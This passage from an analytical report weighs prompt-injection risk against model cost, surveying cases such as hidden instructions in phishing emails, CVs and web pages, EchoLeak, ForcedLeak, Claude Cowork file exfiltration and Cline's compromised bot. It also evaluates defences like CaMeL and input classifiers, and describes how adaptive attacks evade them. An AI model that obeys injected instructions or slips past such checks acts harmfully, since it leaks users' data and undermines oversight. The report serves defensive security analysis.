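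This supports the idea that cheap models are weaker, but the small models in the test aren't much like the ones a shop would rent. Two have 0.8 and 2.6 billion parameters, and the third, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024. The commercial group is more relevant and includes a budget model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, alongside GPT-5.4. But the two models together followed an injection only five times in 800 trials, too few to tell whether the cheaper one was worse. Size didn't help above 8 billion parameters. The large models did slightly worse than the medium ones, though that could be chance.

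The format of the page also greatly affected how often models followed the injection. They did so in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with either the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. Most site owners hide their injections from human readers, for example in white text on a white background. HTML code and snapshots preserve signs that the text was hidden, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

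Khodayari and colleagues conclude that format mattered more than model size alone. That may be too strong, because about a fifth of the HTML trials and a quarter of the raw-response trials failed due to length. Plain text and snapshots give the fairest comparison, since trials with those formats rarely failed. Plain text was about 3.5 times as risky as a snapshot, and small models were about 3.5 times as easy to manipulate as large ones, so on these figures format and size mattered about equally.

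HTML uses many more tokens than plain text, so operators who want to cut costs have a reason to strip it out. In this test, doing so could reduce robustness as much as switching from a large model to a small one.

The models in the test could only write summaries, so a successful attack typically produced a strange or useless summary, which is much less harmful than a leaked customer record. The test can't show how often the same models would have obeyed a more plausible request if they'd had an email tool. In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, as also happened in Fisher's test.

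If the shop used a small model to read random web pages as plain text, the model would follow fewer than one injection per million pages (8 injections × 8% followed). Most attackers would rather write to the shop directly than wait for its model to read their page.

### Injections in email

In July 2025, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described malicious prompts hidden inside harmless-looking emails. A campaign that the company analysed in October 2026 targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each message carried a password-protected attachment for the person to open and a hidden instruction that could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

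Later that month, the email security company Sublime Security found similar hidden instructions in ordinary invoice fraud. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes messages that appeared to come from company founders or chief executives and asked financial controllers to pay invoices of around $88,000. The messages also contained invisible text instructing any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the invoice to an address that would probably reach the target's own finance staff. This request is harder to recognise as an attack than an order to send data to a stranger, because forwarding invoices may be the agent's job.

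Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent doesn't report any model forwarding the invoice. He also doesn't say which models did what, so we can't tell from his account whether the cheaper ones did worse.

Attacks like these seem to be a small part of what Sublime sees. Its researchers Bertiger and Wescott write that prompt injection "in headline form" makes up less than 1%, but they don't say of what. Far more often, attackers hide harmless text in a phishing email to make an AI spam filter classify the message as safe. One message contained small print from an Adidas newsletter, and another contained part of a romance novel. Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, but the hidden text contains no instructions, so the technique falls outside the definition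 used for the attack tests.

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a phishing campaign whose hidden text imitated browser data and an AI model's own reasoning, apparently to distract a security scanner from the malicious link. Sublime's system caught the campaign.

An AI spam filter is probably the most exposed model a company has, because it reads every message, including those that never reach an inbox. That volume also means it has to be cheap to run. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of the hidden-text tactic that week and that he hadn't seen it work. But one unique case can reach thousands of inboxes, and a company that sells email security has more reason to publish the attacks it caught than the ones it missed. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email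 agents and tools* advertises protection against the same threat.

Searching for hidden text can overcount prompt injections or miss them. Microsoft (2026) searched email for invisible characters that can carry hidden instructions. Its first search flagged the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft corrected this, the search found finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past filters. A sharp rise in detections on February 9 would have looked like a wave of prompt injection to anyone who didn't read the messages. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack on an email summariser that such a search would miss because it contains no hidden text.

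### What attack share a company should assume

None of these reports gives the share of all email that carries an injection, which the break-even calculation needs. The best measurement of what people send when they have something to gain comes from job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Their detector searches for text that people can't see, such as white or microscopic letters, and then uses a language model to decide whether each passage is an attempt at manipulation.

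It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. Some of these are false alarms, since the detector's precision was 86%, but Zhang and colleagues consider 1% a lower bound because the detector also misses cases. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained only hidden skills, experience or other keywords, with no instructions. Applicants were doing this before employers commonly used language models to screen CVs. The rate in the longer-running of the two collections was 0.6 to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

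Hidden instructions, the kind of attack used in the tests of commercial models, were much rarer. They made up 9.5% of the flagged CVs in the more recent collection and 4.3% in the other. That comes to about 140 CVs altogether, or one in 1,400, though the rate in the more recent collection was about one in 900. All the instructions were readable sentences, and Zhang and colleagues found no optimised strings like those GCG produces.

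On the earlier figures, upgrading from Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 costs an extra $0.0057 per message and lowers the attack success rate by 3 percentage points. At those rates, the upgrade saves money if a compromise costs more than $0.19 times the number of messages per attack.

| Untrusted input | Share carrying an attack | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Web page with attempted data theft or harmful commands | About 1 in 8 million | $1.5 million |
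| Web page with any confirmed injection | About 1 in 124,000 | $24,000 |
| CV with hidden instructions | About 1 in 1,400 | $270 |

The break-even loss varies by a factor of more than 5,000, far more than it varied with the price of the models. An employer could plausibly lose $270 by interviewing one unsuitable candidate, so the upgrade might be worth the money for a company that screens CVs, if it delivered the 3 points. But it wouldn't help against the hidden keywords, because once software has extracted the text from a CV, a hidden list of programming languages looks the same as a visible one. Even a very robust model has no basis for flagging it.

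Most people who write to the shop have less to gain from an attack than a job applicant does, but a customer who wants a refund has a similar incentive. The shop should therefore expect more attacks among refund requests than among questions about delivery times. One attack per 100,000 messages is still a reasonable middle assumption for a general support inbox. For refund requests, the shop could also check whether its decision would change at one in 1,000, where the break-even loss is only $190. Where senders have nothing to gain, one in a million may be closer. These rates are judgements based on web pages and CVs, since nobody in these reports counted injections in support email.

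An average share is also a poor guide to targeted attacks. The invoice fraudsters chose financial controllers and appear to have researched their addresses. A finance inbox could receive no injections for a year and then several in one morning.

### Assistants that leaked private data

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's files and messages, leak internal data. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. The vulnerability, known as EchoLeak, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to Shekhar's *Prompt Injection via Email*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

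The public register of vulnerabilities lists EchoLeak as a flaw in Copilot, not in a particular model. A more robust model might have ignored the instructions in the email. But following them wouldn't have leaked any data without a way to send it out. Copilot's interface provided one by automatically loading an image from an address that the attacker had influenced.

*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar flaw in the email program Superhuman. When a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, an injection in one email made it send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. Willison traces the flaw to a rule that let the program load images from a Google address, where Google's form service also accepts data. Superhuman issued a fix.

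Salesforce's Agentforce had the same kind of weakness in 2025. Noma Security, which named the flaw ForcedLeak, put instructions into a web form for enquiries from potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent could send customer records to a web address that Salesforce still trusted. Its registration had expired, and Noma had bought the address for about five dollars. Salesforce recovered the address and restricted where its agents could send data.

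All three products met every condition of Willison's lethal trifecta: they could access private data, read untrusted content and send data out. Stopping them from sending data out protected customers whichever model they used and didn't add to the cost of each message, so the main fault was in what the products allowed.

The choice of model may still have mattered. If the same injection had failed 99 times out of 100 against a stronger model, upgrading would have prevented most leaks before anyone discovered the open channel. We can't tell from the reports, because each describes an attack that worked on one product and none compares models. Agentforce customers can choose from several models, so knowing that an attack worked on Agentforce doesn't tell us which tier of model was running.

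### Claude Cowork with a cheap and an expensive model

One case does include two model tiers. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor tested Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer. A document with hidden instructions made the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account. PromptArmor demonstrated this with Haiku, then found it could also manipulate Opus 4.5 into leaking files.

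Opus 4.5 cost five times as much per token as Haiku 4.5, but using it didn't fix the vulnerability in Cowork. The agent ran in an isolated environment that blocked most internet connections but allowed those to Anthropic's own service, which could also receive files for someone else's account. Data could likewise leave Copilot and Superhuman through trusted addresses.

The test can't show that Haiku and Opus were equally easy to manipulate. In the 2025 Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5. At those rates, an attacker would need about 53 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success against Haiku, and about 138 against Opus. A researcher who can practise in private will eventually succeed against both models and report a success for each.

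The difference in rates could still matter, though more against careless mass attacks than against a patient attacker who can buy the same product. An attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies would compromise about 130 of them at Haiku's rate and 50 at Opus's. An attacker who first tests emails on their own copy of Cowork and sends only the version that works would do about as well against either model.

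### Cline's bug-report bot

The incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, is more serious because it went beyond a demonstration. Cline had a bot, built on Anthropic's Claude, that read each new bug report on its public project page. Anyone could file a report, and the bot could run commands. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take over the bot by putting an instruction in a report's title, and could then try to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. About a week later, someone used stolen credentials to publish an altered version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. It was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

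The bot was highly exposed and had far more privilege than it needed. Sorting bug reports only requires reading and labelling them, so a bot limited to those tasks could have mislabelled a report but not endangered a software release. The bot's jobs also shared storage with the release process, so a takeover of a minor job could spread to an important one.

A more robust model would have made the attack harder but probably wouldn't have prevented it. Filing bug reports is free, and an attacker can delete or reword a failed one. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds. But Cline's staff might have noticed that many strange reports, so a more robust model could have given them some time to respond.

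The harm also reached people outside the company. Cline had to withdraw a release and replace its credentials, but its users also found software on their computers that they hadn't asked for, so f in the earlier inequality was well below 1.

### Chatbots on ordinary websites

A small shop doesn't have a large security team like those at Microsoft and Salesforce, and is more likely to add a ready-made chatbot to its website. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, which pass messages between a website's visitors and a commercial model. More than 10,000 public websites use them.

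Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites, didn't protect the record of the conversation that travels between the visitor's browser and the chatbot. A visitor could therefore alter the record of a support chat, for example, so that the assistant appears to have already approved a refund. A stronger model might treat this as suspicious, but it can't check the record, and a good assistant should normally stay consistent with its earlier answers. The plugin's developer can fix the problem by keeping the record on the server.

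Fifteen of the plugins could also collect text from the website to help the chatbot answer questions, but they didn't separate the shop's own product descriptions from outsiders' text, such as customer reviews. About 13% of e-commerce sites had already exposed their chatbots to outsiders' text this way. Someone could plant an instruction in a review, and the chatbot might follow it while talking to a different customer.

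These sites come closest to the situation in the original claim, with a low-budget operator, a public chat window and no security staff. The weaknesses were in the plugins, not the models, which suggests that cost pressure may do as much damage through cheap, carelessly written software around a model as through the model itself. An attacker's potential gain depends on the site. If a chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, an attacker might get it to give a wrong answer but couldn't use it to take customer data.

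### Which breaches become public

Most public cases involve well-known products or tools, which researchers have good reason to choose. A flaw in Copilot affects many companies and earns its discoverer attention, while a flaw in one shop's inbox would probably go unreported. Well-known products may also use better models than the average small deployment, which would bias the public record against the claim that cost pressure pushes the least robust models into the most exposed roles.

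An invented example shows how strong the bias could be. Suppose there are 1,000 small deployments with cheap models, 60% of them breakable, and 50 famous products with strong models, 20% of them breakable. If researchers test 40 of the famous products and five of the small deployments, they will report, on average, eight breaches of strong models and three of cheap ones. A reader who counted the reports would conclude that strong models were the bigger problem, although the cheap deployments were three times as likely to be breakable and 20 times as numerous.

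Case reports may also be biased in the opposite direction, toward overstating the risk. They leave out cheap models that have read strangers' messages for years without an incident, because a company has nothing to announce when an attack fails or never comes. A thousand deployments without a reported incident would be evidence that the risk is small, but only if someone had checked them for hidden compromises.

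Company reports would be much more useful if they included the model's name and version, its thinking setting and the format in which it received the text. The company could then replay the same injection several hundred times on a cheaper and a more expensive model, with the original permissions and with reduced ones. At a few cents per run, this would cost less than an hour of an investigator's time and would show how much of the breach an upgrade would have prevented.

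## Tests of systems that limit what an exposed model can do

In most of these breaches, the model that read the attacker's text could also reach private data or run commands. Some newer designs separate these jobs. Their developers assume that attackers will sometimes manipulate the model that reads untrusted input, and try to limit what attackers gain by doing so. If such designs work, a cheap model could be a sound choice for reading email.

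### A reader without tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A planner has tools and receives only text from people the operator trusts, while a reader with no tools processes the untrusted text. Ordinary software between them stores each piece of untrusted text under a name, such as EMAIL, so the planner can decide what happens to the text without receiving it.

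Suppose the shop receives a request for a refund on a broken kettle, with a hidden instruction to include the last five customers' addresses in the reply. The system could handle the message like this:

1. The software saves the message as EMAIL.
2. The planner, which has seen only the shop's own instructions, writes a plan: label EMAIL, find the order number, look up the order, draft a reply and send it to the sender.
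3. The reader returns a label and an order number. The software accepts the label only if it is on the shop's list, and the number only if the order belongs to the sender.
4. The software looks up the order and gives it to the reader, which writes a reply. The software saves the reply as DRAFT.
5. The software sends DRAFT to the sender.

Even if the reader follows the hidden instruction, it can't leak the addresses, because the plan never retrieves other customers' records and the reader has no way to request them. The attacker can still make the reader choose the wrong label or write a bizarre reply, but that reply goes only to the attacker.

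The risk is higher if an employee acts on what the reader writes. A summary might include a false claim that a manager has already approved the refund. Willison also warns that a manipulated reader could persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

The planner must never receive the reader's free text, which could contain a new injection. Willison makes an exception for output that software can check, such as a label from a fixed list. In a related design he describes, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant, so an attacker can reverse that result but can't use it to pass on an instruction.

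OpenClaw's suggested reader agent lacks this protection, because it passes a summary to the main agent. An attacker who manipulates the reader agent could put an instruction in the summary, so the robustness of both models still matters.

### What CaMeL adds

The two-model design has a gap, because an attacker can change the data a plan uses without changing the plan itself. Customers sometimes ask for a reply at a different address, so the shop's plan might tell the reader to find the right address in the email. A manipulated reader could return the attacker's address, and the software would send the order details there.

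Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the planner writes its plan as a short program before any model reads the untrusted text. A special interpreter then runs the program and tracks which values were derived from which others. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, each value carries tags for where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these tags against the operator's rules before a tool runs.

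In the shop's system, the order details would carry a tag that lets only the staff and the customer read them. DRAFT would inherit the tag because the reader used those details to write it. If the reader returned a stranger's address, the interpreter would block the message or require an employee's approval. An attacker can't bypass this check by changing the wording of the email, because the interpreter checks tags and doesn't interpret the text.

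However, someone has to write and maintain the rules, a burden Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that people who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

### Security and lost usefulness

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated jobs for agents. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and repeated each combination up to three times. They also tested Randori, their own system, which enforces similar rules. The table gives their results for two models. The totals differ because some of the CaMeL runs didn't finish.

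| System | GPT-5.2: tasks completed without attack | GPT-5.2: successful attacks | MiMo-v2.5: tasks completed without attack | MiMo-v2.5: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, data rules off | 67% | 1 of 240 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, data rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, rules always on | 75% | 2 of 432 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

With the data rules off, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the user's task didn't involve, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. A plan fixed in advance is usually enough to stop those attacks. Turning the rules on stopped the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

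The rules might protect better against a determined attacker than these figures suggest. AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker who knew about CaMeL would probably try to change a value, such as an address or an amount, instead of the plan.

Randori avoids most of the loss by letting the planner approve some uses of untrusted data in advance. For example, if the user asks it to pay a bill stored in a file, the plan can let the payment tool use the amount in that file. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this permission by replacing the file's contents with a false payment request. Randori would have blocked both attacks without such permissions. However, on the two models that Garby and colleagues tested without them, it completed 10 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks.

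A plan can also be too flexible. When the user told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. With the data rules off, whoever wrote the file could then choose the action.

Companies often have one agent pass work to others, which creates another weakness. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which CaMeL protected each agent separately. The main agent asked for a summary of some job applicants and pasted it into its request to a messaging agent. The summary contained an injected instruction, which the messaging agent's planner treated as part of a trusted request, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

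Multi-CaMeL sends untrusted text through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. A test on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo ran 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Success without CaMeL | Success with CaMeL on each agent | Success with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
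| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The choice of model could change the attack success rate by 36 percentage points without isolation, but by at most half a point with CaMeL on each agent. This supports the idea that a good design can make up for a weak model, although the attacks again came from a fixed list and the data rules were off.

On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the planner had to plan before seeing the data. For example, if a customer mentions that a kettle caught fire, an ordinary agent could alert the safety team, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its plan already allowed for this.

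### Can the reader be a small model?

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using a smaller model as the reader, because extracting information is easier than planning. A smaller model would be faster and cheaper, and it could run on the user's computer so that private messages never leave that computer.

The design supports this suggestion, but these tests don't measure it directly because Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model as planner and reader in each run. A direct test would keep the planner fixed, vary the size of the reader, and attack each version of the system. The stronger models generally lost less usefulness under isolation, probably because they wrote better plans, so it makes sense to spend money on the planner first.

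A small reader has no tools, so manipulating it doesn't let the attacker take any additional actions. It might return false information more often than a larger one, but the software can reject a label that isn't on the list or an order number that belongs to someone else. A cheap model is therefore a sound choice for the exposed role in the shop's sorting and order lookups, provided that the planner never sees its free text and no important decision depends on an answer the software can't check.

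Running the planner on every email could cancel out the savings. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 read 1,000 tokens of instructions and wrote a 300-token program each time, it would cost $0.0050 per email, almost as much as the $0.0057 for upgrading the reader from Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5. But the shop does the same job each time, so the planner or a human developer can write the program once. The cost is then about $0.0005 per email if Haiku reads each message twice, to label it and to draft the reply.

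### Input classifiers and action blockers

An operator can also leave the agent as it is and add safeguards around it. An input classifier scans incoming text before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. An action blocker checks what the model is about to do, such as send an email, and blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic combines the two in a setting called auto mode.

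Anthropic says the classifier that blocks actions in auto mode first gives a one-token answer, block or allow, and reasons about the action only if that first check flags it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. An attacker's text therefore can't reach it directly, though a manipulated agent might copy some of that text into a tool call.

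In its Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports attack success rates with and without these safeguards. The table shows the rates per attempt with thinking on.

| Test and safeguard | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, input classifiers | 7.03% to 2.09% | 0.31% to 0.09% | 0.56% to 0.18% | 0.45% to 0.41% |
| Computer use, input classifiers | 7.14% to 5.11% | 2.25% to 1.46% | 0.54% to 0.25% | 0.82% to 0.46% |
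| Browsing, auto mode | 31.5% to 0.08% | 0.93% to 0% | 3.70% to 0% | 29.7% to 0% |

In browsing, auto mode nearly eliminated the differences between the models. The 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is one success in 1,290 attempts. The improvement was smaller in coding and computer use, possibly because those tests used only the input classifiers, while an attack on auto mode also has to get past the blocker.

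Even with input classifiers, Opus 4.8 had a higher attack success rate in coding and computer use than any of the newer models had without them. The classifiers also offered little protection against persistent attackers in some cases. Attackers broke eight of the 14 computer-use scenarios for Opus 4.8 with classifiers on and seven with them off.

Even if no attack on auto mode succeeds in 129 scenarios, the true share of breakable scenarios could be as high as about 2%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 a researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs, using an attack that Anthropic's outside evaluators hadn't tested.

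### Safeguards on cheaper models

Anthropic's tests don't include a Haiku model, but Nguyen and colleagues tried several defences on five small or inexpensive models. They chose tasks where the models were especially vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 58.2%. Two classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, reduced the rate only to about 44%. Both were designed to catch harmful conversations, and an injected instruction in a file may not look harmful.

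Explicit warnings in the prompt against following injected instructions worked better, reducing the rate to 14.3%. A 200-token warning on Haiku 5.5 would add only $0.00002 per email. The effect on ordinary work varied a lot between models. With the warnings, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate rose by 42 percentage points, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 17.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares filters with CaMeL on newly written attacks. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. Another filter, based on the small language model DeBERTa, stopped as many attacks as PromptArmor but let the agent complete only 40% of its tasks. The attack success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each defence was tested on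 about 40 cases. If so, PromptArmor let through only two more attacks than CaMeL, but the difference in task completion is too large to be chance.

### What safeguards add to the bill

If an input classifier cost as much per token as Haiku 5.5, scanning a 2,000-token email and returning one token would cost about $0.0002. That would raise the shop's bill by two-thirds but would still cost far less than upgrading to Sonnet. An action blocker that read 1,000 tokens before each reply would add another $0.0001, plus a little for the cases that need reasoning.

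False alarms could cost much more than the scan itself. Suppose the classifier wrongly stops one email in 100, and an employee who earns $20 an hour spends a minute checking each one. The labour adds $0.0033 per email, about 16 times the cost of the scan. If one email in 100,000 contains an attack, the employee will see about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, and may stop checking carefully. At two false alarms per 100 emails, the classifier would cost more than upgrading to Sonnet.

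In the coding test, classifiers stopped about 70% of otherwise successful attacks on three of the four models. If a classifier did the same for a shop where 3% of attempts to manipulate the model succeed, that rate would fall to 0.9%. The classifier would then pay for itself if a compromise costs more than about $950 with no false alarms, or about $16,700 with one false alarm per 100 emails. The second figure is close to the $19,000 break-even for the upgrade in the earlier example, so the shop should measure false alarms on its own email before choosing between the classifier and the upgrade.

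### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Classifiers are often small models that read hostile text, so they can have the same weakness as the models they protect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including four classifiers. For the classifiers, a program revised each attack using the classifier's confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against systems protected by three of the classifiers and 71% of the time against the fourth. One successful injection was written as a company policy requiring the assistant to log every calendar change by deleting a file.

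Someone who emails the shop doesn't see the classifier's score, so these rates probably overstate what an ordinary attacker could achieve. But an attacker can download a public classifier and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

Prompt-based defences did no better. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, or marking which text to trust, kept the success rate of a fixed list of attacks to about 1%, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. The warnings that Nguyen and colleagues tested might fail in the same way, since their tests also used a fixed list.

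None of the twelve defences separated the reader from the planner, as CaMeL does. Clever wording doesn't work on CaMeL's interpreter, but attackers can look for bugs in it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could miss a leak when a secret value made a program skip a step, because the interpreter only tagged values in the steps it ran. CaMeL also retried failed programs outside the part of the system that tracked data, so an attacker could learn a secret one bit at a time by seeing which attempts failed. Developers can fix such bugs once for every customer, whereas attackers will keep trying new wording on a classifier.

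### When the answer is the decision

Isolation helps least when the reader's answer decides what happens. Suppose the shop refunds a purchase automatically if the reader reports that the item arrived broken. An attacker only needs to make the reader answer "yes", without changing the plan or sending data anywhere, and the software can't check whether the item really was broken. The false payment requests that got past Randori worked for the same reason.

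A more robust reader would be more likely to ignore a hidden instruction to answer "yes", so upgrading would reduce successful prompt injections. Ordinary fraud would remain, because neither the new reader nor a human employee reading the same email could reliably detect a customer who lies about the kettle.

The shop can limit both by restricting the refunds that a "yes" can trigger. It could refund each real order only once, to the original card, and up to $50. A single successful attack would then cost at most $50, which is too little to justify the upgrade in the earlier examples. An employee could review requests for larger refunds, and should see the original email as well as the reader's summary.

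The same test applies to other roles. A content moderator's label is also a decision, and the software can't correct it without judging the post itself, so a stronger model may be worth paying for in that role.

### Who gets these protections?

Published results from tests run with safeguards may not apply to the model that a company rents. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguarded browsing figures come from its own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. Customers who build their own software through the API get the model without those safeguards, according to VentureBeat, which advises buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to them. A shop that connected Haiku to its inbox through the API would have to add its own protection. Developers can also put fewer safeguards on their cheapest tier, as with GPT-5.6 Luna.

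VentureBeat reports that Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, which combines an input classifier with a check on the agent's behaviour, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. But Nasr and colleagues defeated its classifier, PromptGuard, more than 90% of the time. They tested PromptGuard without the behaviour check, so the full system may be harder to defeat.

Free software still takes time to set up. Suppose an engineer who costs $75 an hour needs 40 hours to separate the reader from the planner and write the rules, which comes to $3,000. A shop with 10,000 emails a month could instead upgrade from Haiku to Sonnet for $57 a month, so $3,000 would cover more than four years of the upgrade. A company with 10 million emails a month would spend that much on the upgrade in less than two days.

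Operators of large deployments therefore have the best reason to combine a cheap reader with isolation. A small shop saves very little by using the cheap model and is also the least likely to pay for a design that would make the model safe to use. A chatbot vendor could spread the $3,000 over thousands of small shops, but most of the website chatbot plugins described earlier don't even separate the shop's text from strangers' text.
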